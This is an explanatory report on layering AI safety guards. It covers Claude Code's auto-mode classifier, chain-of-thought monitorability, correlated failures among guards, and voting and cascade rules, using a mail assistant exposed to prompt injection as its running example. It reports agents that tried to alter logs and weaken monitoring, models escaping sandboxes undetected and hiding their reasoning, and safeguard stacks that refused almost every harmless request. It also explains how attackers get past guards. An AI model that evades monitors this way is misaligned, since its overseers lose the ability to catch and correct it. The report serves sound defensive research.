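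Other misses happen because the classifier lacks information. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned at launch that a risky action might pass if the classifier knew too little about the user's systems. After red-teaming by Apollo Research, an outside safety firm, Anthropic began telling the classifier whether code is about to go to a public, private or trusted destination, and whether a command would discard unsaved work. A company can also use the settings to list the storage and web domains it trusts.

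Such facts, like the lawyer's address in the company's records, add context without creating a way to persuade the guard. In the most serious cases, Anthropic has also made the classifier ignore the user's consent. By default, it should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, and a user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### Compared with a person who approves each action

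Whether a guard that misses 17% of real overreach is good enough depends on what it replaces. Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a programming study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran, even if the tester approved it.

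The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other let through, and the rest of the table follows from these figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

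The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

The study probably makes people look somewhat worse than they are at work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a programmer might be more careful with an employer's database. The planted commands were also easier for the classifier, which missed 11% of them but 17% of the 52 real cases of overreach. The comparison with people would look different on those real cases, since some were included because an employee had refused them. The study does not report false alarms for either people or the classifier, and the company that published it sells the product. Still, these objections cannot fully explain a gap of 800 to 6.

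Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. From May to June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged and had a model grade the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users choose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may do different work.

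The study also doesn't show that human judgement is useless. People seem to pay attention when a question is rare and the answer matters. By Anthropic's more recent count, Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of whole plans. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It would make sense for the mail assistant to ask the employee about an address the company has never used, but not about every message.

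### What a monitor loses without the reasoning

A monitor that never reads the agent's reasoning misses the most direct evidence of the agent's intent. If the mail assistant sends the contract to an address that differs from the lawyer's by one letter, the reasoning might show whether the agent made a mistake or followed an instruction in a stranger's email. It might also reveal a plan whose steps each look innocent.

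Anthropic's answer is to use both kinds of monitor. A guard that checks actions can stop an agent that hides its intentions, provided the action itself breaks a rule. A guard that reads the reasoning can catch an agent whose actions look harmless but whose reasoning reveals its intentions. How well the second guard works depends on how much the reasoning still reveals. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail just when the reasoning is the main clue.

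In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported the fairly encouraging finding that models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning, which makes it harder for them to keep something out of it. In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* presented a report, based on interviews with 25 experts, which warned that this sort of evidence might erode. By December, the institute had measured the erosion in new models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a system. Taylor and colleagues report that some of the properties behind monitorability have weakened faster than the institute expected.

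One of these properties is that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem. A monitor that reads this reasoning misses anything the model works out without writing it down. According to AISI figures in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps down. The limit for the models tested before it was about six minutes. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* had found, on a broader mix of tasks, that this kind of limit doubled roughly every year from 2019. At that pace, the rise from six minutes to 40 would have taken almost three years.

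Newer models are also better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models do it unprompted. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) partly explains the trend using OpenAI's research. Better basic training lets a model do more without written reasoning, and later training by reward, or on other models' text, can give it more control over what it writes. Pachocki calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

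Reasoning text is still useful for now. OpenAI reported that some of its agents had tried to alter their own logs and weaken the monitoring of its internal work, and that their reasoning still showed what they were doing. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that any agent had succeeded in tampering with the reasoning. These findings are only partly reassuring, because developers are most likely to discover the incidents in which the reasoning openly shows what the agent is doing.

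Monitors that check only actions are also becoming less effective, so developers should not rely on actions alone. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked what they did but not what they wrote. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor still caught nearly every case in which escaping required the most complicated actions.

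AISI therefore still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. In OpenAI's tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned that a monitor was present, so even telling an agent about the monitor can reduce the evidence available to it.

### What to withhold in the mail assistant

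A company could divide the material among the mail assistant's guards as follows, with a separate monitor for the agent's reasoning.

| Guard | Receives | Does not receive | Can no longer judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The employee's request, and his job from the login | Mail, files, reasoning | Whether the file he wants will turn out to be sensitive |
| Screen on incoming mail | The message and the employee's request | Reasoning | Why the agent opened the message |
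| Monitor of tool calls | The employee's messages, the call, facts from company records | Mail, reasoning | Where the agent got an address |
| Monitor of reasoning | The reasoning and the calls | The original mail | Whether the agent has understood the mail correctly |
| Output classifier | The request and the reply | Mail, reasoning | Whether the reply agrees with its sources |

The screen on incoming mail has to read what strangers write, so the company should limit what the screen can do. It can add a warning or hold a message back, but it should not be able to approve anything. If a stranger fools it, the agent gets no warning, but the monitor of tool calls must still approve the action. The screen may see the employee's request, which strangers don't write and which helps it tell relevant instructions from suspicious ones. It should not see the agent's reasoning, which an earlier message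 may already have influenced.

The monitor that reads the agent's reasoning should also be able to raise an alarm but not overrule one, because that reasoning may contain a persuasive excuse or a passage copied from a hostile email. A good excuse can then stop this monitor from raising an alarm, but it can't get a transfer approved.

Withholding the mail causes the most trouble for the monitor of tool calls. Suppose the lawyer really has changed her address and has written to say so. The monitor finds an address that isn't in the company's records and can't read her explanation, so it stops a legitimate transfer. But reading the explanation wouldn't settle the matter, because a fraudster would send much the same one. The monitor can ask the employee, who can call the law firm on a number he already has.

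Ordinary software can restore some of the lost provenance. The program that fetches the mail could label the address as coming from an outside message received that morning, without passing on any of the message's words. Such labels should come from a fixed list, because metadata the sender writes, such as a file name or subject line, can carry an instruction as easily as the body of an email can. It is safer to give the monitor the document's number and its classification in the company's records.

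The agent's covering note to the lawyer is harder to handle. The agent writes it, so it could contain an argument aimed at the monitor, but some guard has to read it because it could also contain the confidential figures that the monitor is supposed to keep inside the company. The company could give the note to a separate guard that looks only for confidential data and reports only yes or no to the monitor. A persuasive note could still fool that guard, but it could only change one answer from yes to no.

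None of this helps against an employee who lies about why he wants the contract. The monitor needs his messages to know what he has authorised, and Anthropic's trial without user messages suggests how many legitimate actions the monitor would block if it couldn't read his. The company can still check his claims only against its own records.

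## Measuring whether guards fail independently

The mail assistant now has five guards, and the company hopes that if one misses a theft, another will catch it. That depends on how often the guards miss the same cases. If two guards each miss one attack in ten, the pair might let through one in 100 or one in ten, and we can't tell which from their separate miss rates.

### From two miss rates to one

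Let X₁ equal 1 when the first guard misses a given harmful case and 0 when it catches it, and define X₂ in the same way for the second guard. Their averages over all harmful cases are the miss rates p₁ and p₂. The product X₁X₂ equals 1 only when both guards miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here means

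cov = P(both miss) − p₁p₂

The failure correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so rearranging gives

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For two guards that each miss 10%, the first term is 1% and the square root is 9%.

| ρ | Both guards miss | Share of the first guard's misses that the second catches |
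|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

When ρ is 0.5, the second guard stops nearly half of the attacks that the first one misses, but a company that multiplied the two miss rates would expect it to stop nine tenths.

The correlation can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. If one guard misses 5% and the other 20%, the highest possible value is 0.46, which occurs when the weaker guard misses everything the stronger one misses. A measured correlation of 0.4 can therefore mean that the second guard adds almost nothing. The correlation can fall slightly below 0 if each guard is good at catching what the other misses.

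Overlap between guards is useful when their errors are false alarms, because it reduces the number of harmless requests blocked. Suppose two guards each flag 5% of harmless requests, and a request is blocked if either guard flags it. Together they block 9.75% of harmless requests if their false alarms are independent, but only 5% if they always flag the same requests.

### Separate work, shared mistakes

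Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when some tried to protect critical systems against bugs by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions at once and comparing the results. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its slats and flaps. The calculations behind the method assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. After each program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs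 on a million random inputs.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs.

About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed appeared in programs from different universities. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles works as well as comparing the angles themselves, which fails when the computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

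Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a reply accusing some of them of misstating how it was done. Knight and Leveson had studied one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and had claimed only that several versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need.

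Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the same reasoning to attacks. Take two programs, A and B, that detect intrusions into a computer network. Let θ_A(x) be the probability that A misses a particular attack *x*, and let Q_A be the average of θ_A over the attacks that arrive. Define θ_B and Q_B likewise. Even if the two programs fail independently on any given attack,

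P(both miss) = Q_A·Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the attacks that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too. Suppose 80% of the attacks on the mail assistant are crude and each of two guards misses 1% of them, while the other 20% are skilful and each guard misses 46% of those. Each guard then misses 10% overall. Both miss

0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.46² ≈ 4.2%

of the attacks, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.36, although nothing connects the guards except the difficulty of the attacks.

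Now suppose that half of the attacks are lies by employees and half are instructions planted in mail. One guard misses 2% of the lies and 18% of the planted instructions, and the other does the reverse. Each still misses 10% overall, but both miss only 0.02 × 0.18, or 0.36%, of attacks. A company that knows only the averages can't tell this pair from the previous one, which lets through almost 12 times as many attacks. Littlewood and Strigini therefore want defenders to measure each guard separately for each type of attack. They also warn that the two guards with the best individual scores may not make the best pair.

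Choosing guards for complementary strengths, which Littlewood and Strigini call tailored diversity, requires knowing those strengths. A more common approach is to isolate the guards from causes that could make them fail together, for example by withholding incoming mail from the monitor that checks tool calls. But isolation from one cause doesn't protect against others. Their example is the Internet's 13 root name servers, which direct traffic to the right addresses. Placing the servers far apart protects against fires and floods, but it would not stop an attacker who found a flaw in software that all of them ran.

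Some security specialists object to using probabilities for deliberate attacks. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the defender still doesn't know which attack will come next. That uncertainty justifies using the formula, but an adversary can change its inputs by switching to attacks that both guards miss.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli studied whether combining several classifiers makes an adversary's work harder. In *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems* (2009), they modelled the problem mathematically and used spam to test two common ways of combining classifiers. Their *Multiple classifier systems under attack* (2010) covers simple filters that add up weighted evidence from the words in a message. A filter that relies on a few heavily weighted words is easy to fool, because the spammer has to change only those words. They tested whether combining many filters, each trained on a random sample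 of the messages or a random subset of the words, would spread the weight more evenly. In *Multiple Classifier Systems for Robust Classifier Design in Adversarial Environments* (2010), they described their results on these methods only as "hints" that combinations could be useful. Even if these methods make the combined filter harder to fool, that doesn't show that its parts fail on different messages.

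### Seven safeguards around one model

Developers of language models often recommend several layers of safeguards because the layers look different. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, wrote that nobody had checked whether any two of these layers fail on different inputs. They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open model that is fairly easy to mislead, using 100 harmful requests (which they call behaviours) from a public benchmark. Their attacks took account of the safeguard in place, and they ran each attack three times, so each attack success rate below comes from 300 attempts.

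| Safeguard | How it works | First attack succeeds | Second attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Guard model | A separate language model classifies prompts and answers | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Perturbation aggregator | The model answers several altered copies of the prompt, and the majority decides | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Likelihood filter | Flags text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
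| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations halfway through the model | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Flags unusual tokens without using a model | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations near the model's input | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |

Against the first attack, only the guard model made a large difference. The second attack used about a thirtieth as many tries and did worse against everything else, but it succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that the guard model still withstood about four in five of these attempts. But nearly as many failed with no safeguard in place, so the guard model may have contributed little. This comparison is rough because the attacks on the guarded and unguarded models ran separately. A company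 that had tested only the first attack would have thought the guard model was nearly sufficient on its own.

### Three ways to fail together

To find out whether safeguards fail together, a tester might attack each one separately and compare the lists of behaviours that got through. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that this answers a different question from the one most people have in mind. They separate three quantities:

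- **Shared weak behaviours.** The attacker prepares a new prompt for each safeguard, and the tester asks whether the same harmful requests succeed against both.
- **Shared failure on one input.** Both safeguards receive the same prompt, and the tester asks whether both miss it. The joint-miss formula describes this case.
- **Success against the assembled stack.** The attacker faces all the safeguards at once and adapts to the combination.

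An attacker might get a harmful request past the likelihood filter with one wording and past the guard model with another, even though each safeguard would catch the wording that gets past the other. The safeguards then fail on the same request but not on the same input. Their responses to those two wordings don't show whether the stack would hold, because an attacker who faces both safeguards may find a third wording that gets past both. Some safeguards also change the prompt or the model's answer, so later ones check different material from what they would receive alone.

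#### The control for shared weak behaviours

Some behaviours are easier to get out of the model than others, so the lists of successful behaviours will overlap even if the safeguards have nothing in common. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this overlap by repeating the same attack on the model without safeguards. Success on a behaviour in one run had an average correlation of 0.62 with success on it in another, with a range from 0.56 to 0.66.

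Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, the correlations ran from 0.49 to 0.65. Only five pairs exceeded 0.62, by at most 0.026, which is well within the scatter of the control, so these correlations on their own are not strong evidence of shared blind spots. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how easily the unguarded model produced each behaviour, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

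This means we can't use the experiment to attribute the safeguards' shared failures to a similarity between particular safeguards, but it doesn't make the safeguards independent. The reason for a shared failure matters when choosing a replacement for one of them, but an attack that gets past both does the same harm whatever the reason.

Pairs that included the guard model had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11. This is weak evidence that the paired guards fail independently, because the guard model blocked so much of the first attack that it had few failures to compare.

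#### The same prompts for every safeguard

Alotaibi and Ahmed next gave 800 attack prompts to every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked a single prompt, so the correlation isn't evidence of a shared weakness. Both also had a correlation of 1 with the unguarded model, which testers should always include in the comparison to identify safeguards that block nothing.

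Counting blocked prompts isn't enough either. On a second model, Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but hardly changed which attacks succeeded, because most of those prompts would have failed anyway.

The probe also shows that a good score on ordinary data may not carry over to attacks or to other harmless requests. On Vicuna, it blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests when they were undisguised, but none of the prompts from the first attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set its threshold to block 1% of a collection of general instructions, but at that threshold it blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless requests.

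#### The assembled stack

All seven safeguards together let 2% of the first attack through, compared with 3% for the guard model alone, a difference too small to interpret. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore removed the guard model and attacked the other six together. They had predicted that 47% of attempts would succeed, by counting the behaviours on which all six had failed in separate tests. The measured rate was 57%, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. Combining the safeguards therefore reduced the success rate by about seven percentage points instead of the predicted 17.

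They also attacked four pairs of guards. Each pair let through more attacks than expected from testing each guard separately. No pair stopped more attacks than its stronger guard did alone, so adding the weaker one would only have cost a company money and annoyed more users.

The gap between the predicted and measured rates was even larger for false refusals. Based on separate tests with 100 harmless requests, all seven safeguards together should have refused 60%. This was below the 81% expected from independent refusals because the safeguards refused many of the same requests. The assembled stack refused 83%, including 23 requests that no safeguard had refused by itself. The refusal prompt and the perturbation aggregator change how the model answers, and together they produced refusals that neither had caused alone. On a second set of 400 harmless requests, designed to provoke needless refusals,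 the stack refused 398.

#### How far the results carry

Both target models are small and date from 2023, and Alotaibi and Ahmed chose Vicuna as the main one because it is weak. On the better-protected Llama-2, the first attack succeeded only about 15% of the time without safeguards. With so few successes, the control ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, too wide a range to judge any pair against. The comparison for the stack without the guard model held up better. That stack let through 6.3% of attempts, compared with a predicted 1.3%, while its best member alone let through 5.3%. All seven safeguards together stopped all 300 attempts on Llama-2, but they also refused every harmless request.

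The study covers single-message jailbreaks, not prompt injection or agents that use tools, so its percentages don't predict how well the mail assistant's guards would work. The labels are also somewhat noisy, because the automated grader gave a different verdict on 4.7% of repeated judgements. That is too little noise to explain the guard model's results but enough to obscure small differences between the others.

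A more basic limitation is that the method needs guards that fail fairly often, while a company most wants to know about guards that rarely fail. If a good guard misses three attacks in 300, those three misses provide little evidence about whether another guard would miss the same attacks.

### Language models make the same mistakes

A company that uses one language model as a guard might add a second from a different developer. This helps only if the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so they would have matched a third of the time by chance. On another set, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13%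 by chance.

When two models both got a question wrong, they were somewhat more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

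Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They compared each model only with models of similar ability from other developers, so a common developer can't explain it. Their measure also corrects for the fact that two accurate models agree often simply because both are right:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

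Goel and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge gives higher marks to models that resemble it. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's. A monitor might similarly overlook the mistakes of an agent built on a related model, though the study tested exam answers, not agents' actions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. With *k* judges and an average correlation of φ̄ between their errors, the number of effective votes is

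n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even a very large panel would be worth no more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Human annotators were more independent, and a panel of ten was worth between four and six independent votes by the same measure.

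These studies used questions with known answers, which may be hard for language models in ways that spotting a theft is not. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides more direct evidence about guards for agents. Yang tested guards on 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, 560 of which were dangerous enough to block. One guard was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of an action, and the others were language models.

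The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one of the language models missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, 1.4% of the actions would have got past both, and 1.3% did. Two language models that each missed 10.5% would have both missed 1.1% of the actions if they were independent, but 5.2% got past both. By the joint-miss formula, their misses had a correlation of about 0.43.

The rules still missed 53% of actions involving cloud systems and similar infrastructure, which they did not cover well. Even if a guard with that miss rate fails independently of another, it lets through about half of what the other misses. Yang then added rules for cloud systems, which cut the rules' own miss rate by a fifth. But the new rules caught nothing that had got past any panel of three language models, so improving one guard's score may not improve the protection the guards provide together.

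Yang did not prove that the rules and the language models fail independently. He had too little data to rule out a moderate connection between their failures, and no attacker adapted to the guards. As Yang points out, someone who has read the rules could word a dangerous action so that it fits none of their patterns.

### Which differences help

A second guard can differ from the first in many ways, and the evidence for each varies greatly.

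| Difference | Does it lower failure correlation? |
|---|---|
| Wording of the instructions, or a setting that makes answers more random | Almost no effect in Kohli's tests |
| Developer | Little or no effect in most tests |
| Architecture | Perhaps slightly |
| Training data | Plausible, but these studies did not test it separately |
| Text against activations | Plausible, but not shown |
| Language model against fixed rules | Yes in Yang's tests, without an adaptive attacker |
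| Material that each guard may read | Plausible, but these studies did not test it |

Developers often rely on using guards from different companies, but this has the weakest support of the larger changes. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was only 0.047 higher within a family than between families, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Yang found no advantage in mixing developers once he excluded a model with poorly documented results. He had three models from one company, and adding a judge from another company helped about as much as adding another from the same company.

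*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests that models fail together partly because developers train on overlapping public text, copy or adapt the same base models and test on the same benchmarks. It also cites experiments in which combining models lowered failure correlation, but reliability improved by less than half of what would be expected if the models failed independently. The choice of models mattered far more than the prompts. A second language model can therefore help, but the company has to measure which one does.

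In Kohli's tests, asking each model to reason in writing before it answered raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and slightly lowered the panel's accuracy.

A probe reads a model's internal activations, so it differs from a text classifier more than another text classifier would. But Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes caught nothing under the first attack on Vicuna, so the experiment could not show whether working probes would fail on different inputs from a text classifier. It did show that a prompt optimised against a probe can move the activations the probe reads into the range of harmless requests. The early-layer probe was also better at telling two collections of harmless text apart than at recognising harm, so it had probably learned to detect topic to some extent.

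For the mail assistant, a fixed rule that checks addresses against the company's records is probably the best guard to pair with a language model that judges transfers. The rule would miss a theft that used an address already in the records, but the language model might catch it because the file has nothing to do with that recipient. A similar argument supports giving guards different material, but the employee's lie can still fool two guards that never read the same email.

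### Estimating the correlation in one's own system

A company can estimate the failure correlation of its guards with a few hundred harmful cases and some harmless ones.

1. **Collect the cases and sort them by type.** For the mail assistant, the types might be false purposes, planted instructions, disguised content and thefts spread over several steps. The collection should include attacks that testers developed against each of the guards, because publicly known attacks alone may make the guards look better than they are.
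2. **Decide what counts as a miss.** One of Yang's models referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% if a referral counted as a catch and 9.8% if it didn't. If nobody will be there to review such cases, they should count as misses.
3. **Run every guard on every case.** In normal use, a case that one guard blocks may never reach the next. In the test, each guard has to give its verdict anyway, with the threshold it will have in use. The same cases should also go to the agent without any guards, to show which attacks would have worked.
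4. **Count the joint misses.** For each pair, divide the number of cases that both guards missed by the total, and solve the joint-miss formula for ρ. Then repeat the count for each type of attack, since a good average can hide one type that both guards miss.
5. **Test the assembled system.** Testers should attack all the guards together and also run the harmless requests through them. If either result is worse than the separate tests predict, the company should use the measured one.

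Suppose the company has 400 attacks that succeed without guards. Two monitors each miss 40 of them and both miss 16. The joint miss rate is 4%, not the 1% that independence would give, and

ρ = (0.04 − 0.10 × 0.10) / 0.09 ≈ 0.33

Yang proposes converting such a result into a number of equivalent independent guards. If *g* is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates (for two guards, the square root of their product), that number is

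n = ln P(both miss) / ln g

Here the effective number of independent monitors is ln 0.04 / ln 0.10, or about 1.4, so the company's two monitors give it the protection of 1.4 independent ones. If the individual miss rates differ a lot, this number exceeds 1 even when the weaker monitor adds nothing, so the company should also count the attacks that each monitor catches and the other misses.

With 16 joint misses in 400 cases, the true joint rate could plausibly be between 2.5% and 6.5%. Smaller tests are more misleading, because the true rate could be 3% even if 100 cases produce no joint misses. If the attacks involve chance, testers should also repeat them several times on the unguarded agent, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did, before attributing overlapping misses to the guards. Two runs are too few, since a third changed the results for both of their models.

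The estimate applies only to the guards, the agent and the attacks in the test, so the company has to repeat the test when any of them changes. The company may not notice a change in a guard that it rents from a developer. Yang requested a specific model as a judge, but the service used an older version for 50 of 112 batches of actions. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the substitution was a log field showing which model was used.

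## Combining and cross-checking the verdicts of several guards

When several guards judge the same action, the system needs a rule for combining their verdicts into one decision. Suppose three guards check every transfer the mail assistant proposes. Each misses 10% of thefts and raises a false alarm on 2% of legitimate transfers, and we assume for now that their errors are independent. A veto rule blocks a transfer if at least one guard objects, a majority vote blocks it if at least two object, and a unanimity rule blocks it only if all three object.

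Let *p* be each guard's miss rate and *f* its false-alarm rate. A theft gets past the veto only if all three guards miss it, which has probability p³. It gets past the majority if at least two miss it:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

The veto stops a legitimate transfer with probability 1 − (1 − f)³. For the majority vote, the formula is the same as for misses, with *f* in place of *p*.

| Rule | Thefts missed | Legitimate transfers stopped |
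|---|---|---|
| One guard alone | 10% | 2% |
| Veto | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Majority vote | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| Unanimity | 27.1% | 0.0008% |

Across 100,000 legitimate transfers and 100 thefts, the veto would stop almost every theft but also about 5,900 legitimate transfers. The majority vote would let about three thefts through and stop about 120 legitimate transfers.

The table compares the rules at fixed thresholds, which is slightly unfair because a company can adjust the thresholds to suit the rule. If it tolerates false alarms on 2% of transfers overall, each guard under the veto can have a false-alarm rate of only about 0.7%. Under the majority vote, each can go up to 8.4%, and a guard with a threshold that low will catch more thefts. To find the better rule, the company should set the thresholds so that both rules stop the same share of honest transfers, and then count the thefts each rule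 misses.

The rule also determines how many guards an attacker has to fool. A thief must fool all three under the veto, two under the majority vote and one under unanimity. Someone who wants to cause false alarms, such as a stranger trying to get a supplier's messages blocked, needs to fool only one guard under the veto but all three under unanimity. A veto makes sense for sending a contract outside the company, because nobody can undo that. For moving a file between internal folders, a majority vote is probably enough.

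A system can also combine the guards' scores before it applies any threshold. Suppose two guards each block at 0.9, and a theft scores 0.8 with both. The theft gets through even if either guard can veto a transfer, because neither score reaches 0.9. A system that averages the scores and blocks above 0.75 would stop it. The lower threshold will block few honest transfers if they rarely get high scores from both guards at once.

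### When three guards share their misses

Suppose that, for any two guards, 4% of thefts get past both, which corresponds to a failure correlation of 0.33. This doesn't determine how many thefts would get past all three guards in a set of three, and the possible range is wide.

| How the misses overlap | Correlation of each pair | Veto misses | Majority misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 0.1% | 2.8% |
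| All three guards share every shared miss | 0.33 | 4% | 4% |
| Exactly two guards share every shared miss | 0.33 | 0% | 12% |

If no theft fools all three guards, the veto catches every theft, but the majority vote misses 12%, more than a single guard does. If the same 4% of thefts fool all three, both rules miss 4%. Each pair of guards misses 4% of thefts together in both cases, so the two cases can't be distinguished by measuring pairs alone.

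Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved this limitation in general and tested what happens in practice. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on 2.3%. Seventeen problems are few, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but other panels show the same pattern. In Kohli's panel, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. Real models therefore seem closer to the case in which some inputs fool every model.

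Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen warn that such failures can cancel the benefit of redundancy. They credit the nuclear industry with developing much of the method for dealing with these failures, starting with a 1975 reactor safety study.

Chen also showed that no vote, cascade or other rule for choosing among models' answers can be right when every model is wrong. Any rule based on guards' verdicts will therefore miss at least the thefts that all the guards miss, unless it also blocks actions that no guard flagged. Averaging the guards' scores can catch some of these thefts, but only those to which at least some guards gave raised suspicion scores. The company should therefore count the thefts missed by all its guards, as well as those missed by each pair.

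### Cascades and what they never see again

Running three guards on every action is expensive. In a cascade, a cheap guard screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to a stronger one. Whatever the cheap guard misses never reaches the stronger one, however good that is. If the first stage misses a share m₁ of thefts and the second misses a share m₂ of those it receives, the cascade misses

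m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂

If the first stage misses 2% of dangerous actions and the second misses 5% of those the first flags, the cascade misses 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.9%. This is higher than the rate for either stage because a cascade blocks an action only when both stages flag it, which makes it a unanimity rule applied in sequence. Claude Code's auto mode has the same property, since its second stage clears some dangerous actions that the first has flagged.

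A cascade, unlike a veto, misses fewer thefts when its guards' failures overlap. Suppose the stronger guard would miss 5% of all thefts if it checked every one, and the cheap guard misses 2%. If the stronger guard's misses include all of the cheap guard's, the cascade misses 5%. If the two sets don't overlap at all, it misses 7%. Choosing guards that fail differently therefore doesn't reduce misses, and the cascade always misses at least as many thefts as either guard would alone.

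A cascade is worth having because it saves computation and false alarms. If the first stage flags 10% of honest transfers and the second wrongly confirms 1% of those, the company stops only 0.1% of honest transfers. With c₁ and c₂ as the costs of running each guard once and *e* as the share of cases passed on, the average cost per case is

c₁ + e·c₂

The first stage should have a low threshold for flagging cases, so that it misses very little and the second stage does most of the sorting. The company can check whether the threshold is low enough by also sending a random sample of unflagged cases to the stronger guard.

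### Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 and 2026

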